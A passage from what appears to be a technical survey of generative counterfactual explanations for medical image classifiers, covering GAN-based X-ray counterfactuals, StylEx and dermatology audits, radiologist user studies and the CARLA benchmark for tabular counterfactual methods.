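In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) adapted Progressive Exaggeration to chest X-rays. The original GAN turns a face into a series of images with rising classifier scores. They explained a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 X-rays, and trained separate GANs for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and fluid in the lungs (oedema).

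A GAN with an encoder may drop small or unusual details, such as a pacemaker. If the pacemaker disappears, a doctor may think that the counterfactual shows another patient. The researchers therefore replaced the ordinary pixel loss with

$$L(x,x')=\sum_j\frac{\sum S_j(x)\odot|x-x'|}{\sum S_j(x)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\bigr),$$

where $x'$ is a reconstruction of the X-ray $x$. A fixed segmentation network supplies $S_j$, which marks the pixels of region $j$, such as the heart or a lung. The first term averages the error within each region before adding the regions up, so small regions count as much as large ones.

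In an invented example, an X-ray of 65,536 pixels has two regions. The heart covers 5,000 pixels with an average error of 0.10, and the rest has an average error of 0.01. The heart accounts for about 45 per cent of an ordinary pixel loss and 91 per cent of the new loss.

The second term of the loss helps preserve pacemakers and other hardware in the reconstruction. An object detector finds the places in the original X-ray that may contain hardware and estimates a probability for each. It then estimates the probabilities for the same places in the reconstruction, and the loss grows if they differ. To train the detector, the researchers drew boxes by hand on 300 X-rays for each type of object.

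The new loss helped, but many devices still disappeared. Of the X-rays with a detected pacemaker, 52 per cent still had a detectable one in the counterfactual, compared with 40 per cent under an ordinary pixel loss. For other hardware, the share rose from 32 to 63 per cent. Singla and colleagues suggest that the detector, which is about 80 per cent accurate, misses some devices that are still there. The loss may also be a reason, because it compares the original only with its reconstructions, made either directly or by translating the counterfactual back, and never with the counterfactual itself. If the GAN hid a pacemaker in a faint pattern in the counterfactual and restored it when translating back, this loss would not penalise the pacemaker's disappearance.

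The researchers compared their method with xGEM, the VAE search that preceded REVISE, and with a plain CycleGAN. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision to the other class.

| | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion | Oedema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration for X-rays | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| xGEM | 91% | 97% | 66% |
| CycleGAN | 43% | 49% | 57% |

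CycleGAN had the lowest, and so best, FID. The new method's was 1.3 to 4.3 times as high, and xGEM's was 3.5 to 12.5 times as high. But CycleGAN's FID was low partly because it often changed the images very little.

The counterfactuals also altered measurements that doctors use. A heart wider than half the chest is a sign of enlargement. The ratio of heart width to chest width rose when the GAN raised the classifier's score for an enlarged heart and fell when it lowered the score. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features, but the result doesn't quite prove this. As with faces, the discriminator trains the generator to make images that look typical of the requested score, so the GAN might enlarge the heart even if the classifier used another sign of the same disease.

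### Twelve radiology residents

Singla and colleagues then asked 12 radiology residents to judge explanations for six X-rays. The classifier had scored two X-rays high for an enlarged heart, two low and two in between. For each X-ray, the residents made their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's decision without an explanation, and then saw three explanations in random order: a heat map, a video loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video of the new method's gradual series. They rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

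| | No explanation | Heat map | CycleGAN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system reached its assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like chest X-rays | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Only the new method improved understanding significantly compared with no explanation, and its lead over the heat map and CycleGAN was not significant. The p-values are only rough, because the analysis treats the 72 answers to each question as independent even though each resident gave six. According to the paper's text, 57 per cent of answers named the new method as the most helpful explanation, but the table lists a mean of 0.24 for it on the same measure.

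The residents' comments explain some of these ratings. Heat maps often highlighted the middle of the heart, although doctors judge its size from its border and the width of the chest. CycleGAN's images looked realistic, but in 23 answers the residents said they could see no change. In 17 answers about each of the two videos, residents noticed changes unrelated to heart size, such as changes in image density.

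Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier may use density as a shortcut. But the CycleGAN was trained without the classifier, and its images drew just as many comments about density, so the density changes may come from differences between the groups of X-rays in the data.

In 23 answers, residents who were shown no explanation claimed to understand the classifier because its decision was correct or because they assumed it measured the heart as they would. People can therefore rate their understanding highly without having learned anything about the classifier.

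### Can experts recognise generated images?

In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested whether experienced radiologists could tell a GAN's chest X-rays from real ones. The GAN, StarGAN v2, turned healthy X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart, pleural effusion or a lung mass. It produced the same sort of image as GANterfactual, but did not explain a classifier. Five radiologists looked at 55 generated and 48 real X-rays and correctly classified 66 per cent as real or generated. They recognised about 58 per cent of the generated images according to the paper's table, or 53.5 per cent according to its abstract, not significantly more than by guessing.

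The radiologists then named the condition shown in each image. On average, they were right for 73.7 per cent of generated X-rays and 58.6 per cent of real ones. For enlarged hearts, the figures were 83.5 and 48.3 per cent. For lung masses, which are small, they were right less often on generated images (25.3 per cent) than on real ones (38.5 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance. Myong and colleagues suggest that the GAN exaggerates large, distinctive signs of disease because these help its images pass the discriminator as real.

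Some of the difference may come from wrong labels on the real X-rays, since algorithms assigned many of those labels. But if GANs produce textbook versions of a disease, their counterfactuals could make a classifier appear to rely on textbook signs when it uses something less obvious.

More recent work on the eye used a diffusion model. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers two real images and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds and asked them to pick the generated one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

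For photographs of the back of the eye, they found the diffusion model's counterfactual in 36.3 per cent of trials, close to chance. With an older method that didn't use a generative model, ophthalmologists found 90.4 per cent of the counterfactuals and AI researchers found 80.6 per cent. The diffusion model did worse on OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. Ophthalmologists did better than chance for every condition and recognised two thirds of the counterfactuals meant to look healthy. The model had filled in the damage in the diseased scans but had not restored the normal thickness of the retina.

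In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eye photographs showed diabetic damage serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81 per cent of real images and 78 per cent of counterfactuals. However, the researchers had picked counterfactuals that more than five people had mistaken for real images in the first test. With only 20 images of each kind, the test could also have missed a moderate difference. Three of the paper's authors took part in the user study.

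Replacing part of a real image with the same part from another patient doesn't guarantee realism either. In *MiMICRI* (2024), Guo, Deng and colleagues swapped segments such as a heart chamber between patients' scans. Two medical experts found this helpful for examining a classifier but doubted that the results were clinically plausible, because the parts of a heart depend on one another. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists reviewed counterfactual X-rays from a StyleGAN for clinical relevance.

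### A search that makes smaller changes

In September 2026, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compared GANterfactual, a diffusion model and a new search method that needs no generator. The tests used brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. Each method had to turn an image the classifier labelled healthy into one it labelled diseased.

The search starts from the most similar image that the classifier labels diseased. An earlier analysis has found a minimal set of pixels in that image that is enough to produce that label. The search selects a small patch at the corresponding place in the healthy image and moves its pixel values step by step towards those in the set. If the classifier's decision on the healthy image doesn't change, the search tries a larger patch.

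On brain scans, the better version of this search changed the decision for 85 per cent of images while staying within a perceptual distance of 0.25. GANterfactual also changed the decision for most images, but it made large changes to them. Measured by pixel differences, every counterfactual was at least as far from its original as the most dissimilar 1 per cent of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. The counterfactuals also resembled one another far more than the original scans did, which suggests that the GAN had learned to turn every brain into much the same picture.

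This failure may not occur with X-rays. The researchers used GANterfactual's default settings and brain data from only 110 patients. Mertes and colleagues had more than 10,000 X-rays for training. On skin lesions, the search succeeded in 67 per cent of cases at a perceptual distance of 0.48, but GANterfactual and the diffusion model succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

The comparison also scores small changes higher and doesn't measure realism. A few altered pixels that change a diagnosis may be just an adversarial example. The researchers accept this because they want to show auditors what the classifier responds to, even if it makes no medical sense. They haven't yet tested whether doctors find such images useful.

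### Was the trust warranted?

Participants who saw counterfactuals trusted the classifier more than those who saw LRP heat maps, but trust is desirable only if the classifier deserves it. Mertes and colleagues had deliberately chosen six X-rays that the classifier got right and six that it got wrong. Participants learned the classifier's decisions but, as the procedure is described, weren't told the correct diagnoses, so they had no good way of knowing that it did no better than chance on these X-rays.

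The classifier was far more accurate on the full test set, so trusting it in general might have been reasonable, but the participants had no evidence of that accuracy either. Mertes and colleagues note that the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite understanding it much less. They suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified and leave the question to future work.

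The study with residents did not include a deliberately faulty classifier. Its CycleGAN videos came closest to misleading counterfactuals, because they were made without the classifier and usually failed to change the classifier's decision about the heart. Residents rated these videos as less relevant to the disease, but their comments suggest they were mostly reacting to the lack of visible change. A counterfactual with a clear, believable and wrong change would be a harder test.

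*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) examined trust in wrong decisions more directly. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive predictions, half of them false, once with heat maps and once with counterfactuals. Latent Shift generated the counterfactuals, using an autoencoder to produce a short video in which the features behind the prediction fade. Ideally, confidence would rise for correct predictions and fall for false ones.

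The radiologists' confidence in the classifier's predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale when the predictions were correct and by 0.04 when they were false. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. If the ratings were independent, the gap of 0.11 would be about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The radiologists felt that the videos made them more confident that the classifier was using the right feature, but the videos didn't clearly help them detect its errors.

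The results were more encouraging for lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some false cases, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also came to believe that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. Counterfactuals may therefore be better at exposing errors that involve a visible object than errors where the classifier misreads a vague shadow.

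Research on other explanations has had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three, while in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. In one of the ten, 41 medical practitioners saw several types of explanation for chemotherapy decisions, including counterfactuals. The explanations made them more inclined to accept the system's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. However, Guo and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions with tabular data in which counterfactuals reduced reliance on wrong outputs.

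Computer tests can use classifiers with known faults. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used a newer type of generator, based on flow matching, to detect and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on shortcuts. This helps developers, but it doesn't show whether a doctor would notice the shortcuts.

None of the studies with people used deliberately misleading counterfactuals as a control. A study could show two groups of doctors the same X-rays and the same classifier decisions. One group would see counterfactuals from the classifier that made the decisions, and the other would see equally realistic counterfactuals from an unrelated classifier. If trust rose equally in both groups, the doctors would be responding to how convincing the images looked, regardless of whether the images explained the decisions.

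## StylEx: a StyleGAN trained to reproduce the classifier's verdict

A counterfactual X-ray may show both a larger heart and a different image density, which leaves a doctor unsure which of the two affected the classifier. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced StylEx in *Explaining in Style* to change one attribute at a time. They train a GAN to regenerate an image so that the classifier gives it the same score as the original, then search the GAN's internal settings for the few that change the score most.

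### A GAN with the classifier in its training

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, which uses its latent code $w$ in every layer, whereas many generators use the code only in the first. Each layer computes a list of numbers from $w$, and each number scales one of the layer's feature maps, which are grids that record where a pattern such as an edge or a texture occurs. These numbers are called style coordinates, and a StyleGAN has thousands of them. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had already found that a single style coordinate often controls one recognisable attribute of the image.

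An ordinary StyleGAN2 starts from noise, and its training doesn't involve the classifier. StylEx trains an encoder $E$ together with the generator, so that it can start from a real image, and appends the classifier's output $f(x)$ to the code. The style coordinates $s$ and the regenerated image $\hat x$ are then

$$s=A\begin{bmatrix}E(x)\\ f(x)\end{bmatrix}+b,\qquad \hat x=G(s),$$

where training sets $A$ and $b$. Since $f(x)$ feeds directly into the style coordinates, some of them can come to represent whatever varies with the classifier's score.

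Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}+\|\hat x-x\|_1+\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat x,x)+\|E(\hat x)-E(x)\|_1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(\hat x)\,\|\,f(x)\bigr).$$

The first two terms are the usual adversarial loss and StyleGAN2's own regularisation. The next three make the regenerated image match the original in its pixels, in a perceptual distance (LPIPS) and in its code. The last term, the classifier loss, penalises differences between the classifier's scores for the two images. Suppose the classifier gives a retina a 0.9 probability of being diseased. If the regenerated retina gets 0.85, the loss is about 0.01. If the generator leaves out much of the damage and the probability falls to 0.5, the loss is about 0.51.

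Unlike Progressive Exaggeration, StylEx has no term in its objective that rewards a different decision. The discriminator receives regenerated images but never an image with one style coordinate altered, so training doesn't measure whether an image stays realistic after such a change.

### Searching for attributes

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter to the classifier. Suppose the target class is "cat" and the search starts from images that the classifier labels as dogs. For every image $x$, every coordinate $j$ and both directions $d=\pm1$, AttFind regenerates the image with that coordinate shifted and records the change in the raw score for "cat":

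$$\Delta_{x,j,d}=a_{\text{cat}}(\tilde x_{j,d})-a_{\text{cat}}(x).$$

StylEx's search discards any coordinate that raises the average score when moved in either direction, because its effect is inconsistent. It then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. Before selecting the next one, it removes every image whose score rose by more than a chosen threshold from that change alone.

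Removing images keeps the list varied. The table shows invented effects on four dogs, with a threshold of 2.

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Dog 3 | Dog 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Shorter muzzle | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Narrower pupils | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |

AttFind selects the ears and removes dogs 1 and 2. For the remaining dogs, the pupils have an average effect of 2.0 and the muzzle 0.4, so AttFind selects the pupils next, even though the muzzle had the higher average at the start.

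The printed formula subtracts the score of the original image, not the score of the unaltered regeneration, so every difference includes any change in score caused by regeneration. This change can't affect which coordinate has the largest average, but it can push an image over the threshold.

StylEx can explain a single image in two ways. The first is to change each discovered attribute separately and show the changes that most affect the classifier's output for that image. For one face, this gave five versions, each with a single change that considerably affected the age classifier's output. The second is for images where no single change is enough to flip the decision. StylEx changes one attribute after another, each time adding the one that helps most given those already changed, until the decision flips.

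In the paper's example, a classifier labels a leaf as sick, and changing the label to healthy takes three attributes together. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaf's log-odds of being healthy are −2, a probability of 12 per cent. If each attribute adds 0.8, the probability rises to 23, then 40, then 60 per cent. A method that showed only the final image would not show that the new label depended on three separate attributes.

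### Can people recognise the attributes?

*Explaining in Style* reports two user studies. In one, participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then chose which of two more animations showed that attribute again, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison method selects the style coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 that differ most between the two labels.

The researchers also measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision in 1,000 random images per task. The table includes a version of StylEx trained without the classifier.

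| | Recognised, label method | Recognised, StylEx | Flipped, label method | Flipped, StylEx without classifier | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91% | 92% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
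| Retinas with or without macular oedema | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

In the other study, a different group described attributes of faces and pets in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the attribute that most influenced the age classifier. For every StylEx attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common, which was true of fewer than half of the label method's attributes.

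These studies show that an attribute looks similar across images and that people can name it. They didn't test whether participants could use it to predict the classifier's decisions. The naming study used faces and pets because lay people know them, so it provides little evidence that people could name attributes in retinal images.

Including the classifier in training barely changed the flip rates for faces, since an ordinary GAN already learns glasses and wrinkles. It was essential for retinas, because without it the GAN turned every retina into a healthy one, and no change to the GAN's coordinates could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classification, and it took 40 to flip 94 per cent of the images.

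### What the generator never learned

The retinas are an extreme case of a general weakness. StylEx has to regenerate an image before altering it, and this step loses anything the generator can't draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied what GANs leave out when they learn from photographs of bedrooms and churches. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area each kind covered in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

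The GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. To summarise the mismatch, Bau and colleagues applied the FID formula to the areas covered by each type of object. For bedrooms, the distance was 428 for an early Wasserstein GAN, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. Even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

They then examined single photographs with Progressive GAN. They split the generator into early layers $g$ and later layers $G_f$, so that $G(z)=G_f(g(z))$. Instead of looking for the best code, they looked for the best input to the later layers:

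$$r^*=\arg\min_r\;\ell\bigl(G_f(r),x\bigr).$$

The later layers can produce any image that the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an image of a person, neither can the whole generator.

The reconstructions left out people and fences entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them. A poor search could also lose objects, but this one reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so the generator is the more likely cause. The reconstructions look convincing, so a viewer who hasn't seen the original has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

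Bau and colleagues tested neither StylEx nor medical images, and their GANs were trained without a reconstruction or classifier loss. A rough calculation suggests how much these losses help. Suppose 5 of 10,000 training images show a rare growth that covers 200 of 65,536 pixels. Omitting the growth, with an error of 0.5 in each of those pixels, adds less than one millionth to the average pixel loss. If the growth raises the classifier's score from 0.05 to 0.95, omitting it adds 2.65 to the classifier loss for each of the five images. That averages about 0.0013 over all the images, which is still small but more than a thousand times the increase in pixel loss.

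The classifier loss therefore helps preserve the features that the classifier uses, but not those it ignores. If a classifier misses a melanoma because it ignores an unusual feature of the lesion, that feature can disappear from the regenerated image without increasing this loss. A doctor who sees only generated images then can't find out what the classifier missed. Showing the original image next to its unaltered regeneration would at least reveal that the feature had disappeared.

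### Eight medical tasks and a panel of experts

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) used StylEx to audit classifiers for eight tasks on photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. Doctors can perform some of these tasks, such as detecting cataracts, but aren't trained for others, such as telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes.

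The researchers wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The eight classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.70 for poor blood sugar control to 0.97 for abnormal chest X-rays, and four were below 0.8. An attribute that strongly affects one of the weaker classifiers may therefore be of little use for detecting the condition.

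A panel of machine learning engineers, social scientists and medical specialists looked at each attribute and discussed why it might affect the prediction. Six of the paper's authors took part. The table gives some of the panel's findings.

| Prediction | Change that raises the score | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
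| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Portable X-rays of sicker patients |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Link through sex and age |
| Poor blood sugar control | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Unclear, contrary to earlier research |

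The known signs serve as a check on the method, since a useful audit should find an enlarged heart. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner attribute also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have learned to use makeup as a sign of risk.

The other interpretations rest mostly on medical literature and on what the panel knew about the datasets. Even the direction of the exposure effect is uncertain, because the results section describes darker, overexposed X-rays as more likely to be labeled "abnormal", while the abstract links that label to underexposure.

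A panel can also find a reason for almost any result. In one task, the classifier predicted whether a patient was Black, and a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability. High collarbones are typical of portable X-rays taken at the bedside. The panel expected more of these among Black patients because of higher hospitalisation rates, which would have produced the opposite result. It then pointed out that this dataset had relatively more White patients among its portable X-rays. This explanation may well be right, but the panel would also have had one for the opposite result. The researchers call for further investigation.

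Lang and colleagues also found attributes that the experts could see but not describe or explain. They acknowledge that large changes to a coordinate can produce unrealistic images, and that StyleGAN works best on standardised images and can struggle with ordinary photographs of skin, where background, lighting and camera angle vary.

### Dermatologists examine five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a different GAN to audit five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps, and the researchers extracted their networks from the installation files. None of the five performed satisfactorily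 on a set of images with diverse skin tones that was not in its training data.

The GAN is a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration. The original discriminator can reward changes that are merely typical of the requested score, so DeGrave and colleagues designed theirs to compare generated images with all real ones. They trained ten GANs, one for each classifier on each of two datasets. One dataset contained ordinary photographs, and the other contained dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

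For each lesion, the GAN generated one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other rather than with the original. This helps prevent them from mistaking the GAN's omissions for reasons behind the classifier's decision. If the GAN can't draw fine hairs, for example, the hairs are missing from both versions.

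The dermatologists didn't know which version was which. They picked the one that looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words, later with the help of a list drawn from their first answers. They judged 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs for each classifier. The researchers had kept only images that worked for all five classifiers and showed no obvious artifacts. This made the comparison between classifiers fair but may have removed the unusual lesions that GANs reproduce badly.

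All five classifiers responded to the darkness of the lesion, and the dermatologists noted this difference in most pairs. Darker lesions usually got a higher melanoma score, and doctors also treat darkness as a sign of melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm, which had trained only on ordinary photographs and tended to give darker lesions lower scores in dermoscopic images. The classifiers also used the number of colours in a lesion, and some used irregular pigment patterns. Dermatologists look for both.

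The classifiers also responded to features that had little to do with the lesion, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the image. The tint pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".

Tint was the only attribute that DeGrave and colleagues could test directly, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. The scores changed in the same directions as in the audit. For example, pinker images got lower melanoma scores from the classifier DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, one of the apps. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score.

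The same test shows that how often the dermatologists noted an attribute doesn't measure its importance. They noted a pinker background most often for a third classifier, in 42 per cent of pairs, but DeepDerm reacted most strongly to the colour shift. The frequency also depends on how common an attribute is in the images, what the GAN tends to change and what dermatologists can see.

The researchers had no comparable way to add or remove hair or a pigment pattern without altering something else. When they retrained their GANs, the same attributes changed again, so the findings don't depend on a single training run. But every run uses the same images and would repeat the same biases.

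DeGrave and colleagues go too far when they say that their change to the discriminator lets them infer that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. The new discriminator can still reject combinations that are rare in the data, so two attributes that usually occur together may still change together. In a likely example from their own results, malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could mean that the classifier responds to skin colour, to lighting or to both. They concede that they can't distinguish these possibilities from the images, though either would be a concern for patients with dark skin.

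### From an attribute to a cause

A finding such as "thicker eyeliner raises the score for low haemoglobin" combines three claims that need different evidence. The search directly tests one of them, that changing one style coordinate changes the classifier's score. This establishes a causal effect of the coordinate, but not necessarily of eyeliner thickness.

People then call the coordinate "eyeliner". As with entangled attributes in faces, it might also darken the lashes or eyelid skin, and the classifier might respond to that. DeGrave and colleagues settled this question for the pink tint with their colour shift. For eyeliner, one could photograph the same people with and without makeup and compare the classifier's scores.

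The final claim is about patients. Suppose a clinic sees 100 women, of whom 20 have low haemoglobin, and 100 men, of whom 5 do. Half of the women wear eyeliner, including half of those with low haemoglobin, and none of the men do. Low haemoglobin then affects 20 per cent of people with eyeliner and 10 per cent of people without it, although the rate among women is 20 per cent either way. A classifier trained on these patients could use eyeliner to help predict low haemoglobin, but removing the eyeliner would not change a patient's haemoglobin level.

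Lang and colleagues present their attributes as hypotheses and state that their method was not designed to assess causality. The pale eyelid margin could be an unknown sign of diabetes, but they also list makeup, hygiene and medication as possible explanations. To test whether it is a sign, researchers would have to compare the eyelids of people with and without diabetes who are similar in their makeup use, hygiene and medication. They would need repeated observations to learn whether the sign appears before or after the disease.

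Explanations of why a classifier learned an attribute need testing too. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the skin cancer audit, suggested that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, leading the classifier to link hair with melanoma. But in the audit's dermoscopic images, hair was typically associated with a "benign" verdict. Her suggestion might still hold for some of the ordinary photographs, where hair could be associated with "malignant". An easy first test would be to count the hairy images in each class of the training data.

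### Related work since the audits

Later research pursued the same aims with other generators. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* (2024) uses a diffusion model called DiffChest to show what might mislead a classifier about an individual chest X-ray, such as traces of treatment. Readers agreed closely about these confounders, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.8, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good evidence that the confounders are visible, which the StylEx panel could not always say of its attributes, but it doesn't show how much a confounder affects the classifier's decision.

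*Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships* (2025) uses large models trained on both images and text. It criticises generators with an explicit causal model because their assumptions are often unrealistic and their limited resolution can hide biases in a dataset. These limitations matter for audits like the two above, where a causal model would otherwise be an obvious way to separate eyeliner from sex.

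*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) looks for several distinct counterfactuals per image, as StylEx does, but uses a diffusion autoencoder. It encodes the images of a class, clusters the codes, and moves an image's code towards each cluster in turn. Jain et al. tested it by giving photographs of people with blond hair and people with a fringe the same label and checking whether it could recover the two groups.

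The DifCluE paper compares its method with DISSECT, the extension of Progressive Exaggeration that produces several series of images. DifCluE had a better FID, 9.3 against 11.0 for DISSECT, but a separate classifier was slightly less accurate at telling its two kinds of counterfactual apart, at 93 per cent against 95. DifCluE's practical advantage is that a user can ask for more counterfactuals without retraining the generator.

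DifCluE finds its directions from class labels and clusters of images, so the directions describe groups in the data. A classifier might ignore the difference between two of these groups. Explaining a particular classifier would still require measuring its response to each direction, as AttFind does for style coordinates.

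## VAEs, GANs and newer generators compared on the same tests

Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods when presenting a new one, and the new one usually scores best. Two benchmarks are more neutral because neither included a method developed by the people who ran it. One covers tables of personal data and the other images.

### A benchmark for census and credit records

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) collected 11 counterfactual methods in one software library and compared them on census records, the Give Me Some Credit data and the COMPAS arrest data. On each dataset, the methods explained the predictions of a logistic regression and a small neural network. The comparison included no GAN, and it left out C-CHVAE, which two of the five researchers had helped to invent.

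Three of the 11 methods use a VAE. One is REVISE. Another is CEM with an added VAE that is meant to keep its output realistic. The third, CLUE, searches a VAE's latent space as REVISE does, but looks for inputs about which the classifier is certain. With two classes and a probability $p$ of approval, CLUE measures uncertainty by the entropy

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

If an applicant has a 30 per cent probability of approval, the prediction's entropy is 0.61. Raising the probability to 95 per cent lowers the entropy to 0.20, but so does lowering the probability to 5 per cent. Entropy alone therefore can't direct the search towards approval. CLUE reached the target decision in at least 93 per cent of cases in the benchmark's main results, so the tested version presumably used something else to choose the direction.

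The table gives results for the neural network on census records. It includes the average number of immutable features (age, sex and race) changed per counterfactual. A change counts as unnecessary if undoing only that change leaves the decision the same. The measure of realism is the share of the five real records nearest to the counterfactual that the classifier places in the target class.

| | Reached target decision | Immutable features changed | Unnecessary changes | Neighbours in target class | Seconds |
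|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 50% | 0.83 | 4.45 | 23% | 15.7 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 0.09 | 3.77 | 30% | 0.01 |
| DiCE | 100% | 0.17 | 0.53 | 71% | 0.13 |
| CEM | 100% | 0.66 | 3.96 | 26% | 1.1 |
| CEM with VAE | 100% | 1.82 | 9.68 | 12% | 0.9 |
| CLUE | 100% | 1.28 | 8.05 | 82% | 2.7 |
| REVISE | 100% | 1.33 | 8.65 | 20% | 8.3 |

The VAE methods had no advantage in validity, since Growing Spheres, DiCE and CEM also succeeded every time, and they changed immutable features more often. In the credit data, where age is the only immutable feature, REVISE changed it in 96 or 97 per cent of counterfactuals, depending on the classifier, compared with 17 per cent for Growing Spheres and 27 per cent for DiCE. Growing Spheres and DiCE let the user fix features, while REVISE and CLUE as tested did not. Conditioning the VAE on the immutable features, as C-CHVAE does, might therefore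 remove most of this gap.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the methods on distance in two groups, based on whether they model the links between features. Among those that do, REVISE and CLUE made the smallest total changes, and REVISE clearly did best in three of four comparisons. FACE, which returns a real person's record reached through a chain of similar ones, did only slightly worse. But REVISE and CLUE changed the most features, which the researchers attribute to imprecise reconstruction by the decoder.

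The count of unnecessary changes somewhat overstates the problem. Suppose a refused applicant could get a loan with either a higher income or fewer debts, and the counterfactual changes both. The loan is still approved if either change is undone, so both count as unnecessary, even though the applicant needs one of them. A counterfactual well inside the approved group therefore scores badly even if the decoder makes no errors.

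Running CEM with and without a VAE comes closest to a controlled test of what the VAE contributes. With the neural network on census records, adding the VAE lowered the share of neighbours in the target class from 26 to 12 per cent, but with the logistic regression it raised the share from 20 to 43 per cent. Whether REVISE or CLUE was more realistic also depended on the classifier. CLUE led by 82 to 20 per cent with the neural network, and REVISE led by 62 to 33 per cent with the logistic regression.

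On the credit data, all three VAE methods scored 100 per cent on this measure. A high score is easy to get on this data because 93 per cent of the borrowers had no financial distress, so almost any point in the middle of the data has neighbours in the target class.

REVISE took 3.8 to 8.3 seconds per counterfactual, while the plain search usually took 0.03 seconds or less. The plain search took 15.7 seconds in the one case where it also failed half the time. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that the generative methods were the fastest of those that model links between features, but on census records REVISE took almost twice as long as FACE.

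### The same methods in a rival's test

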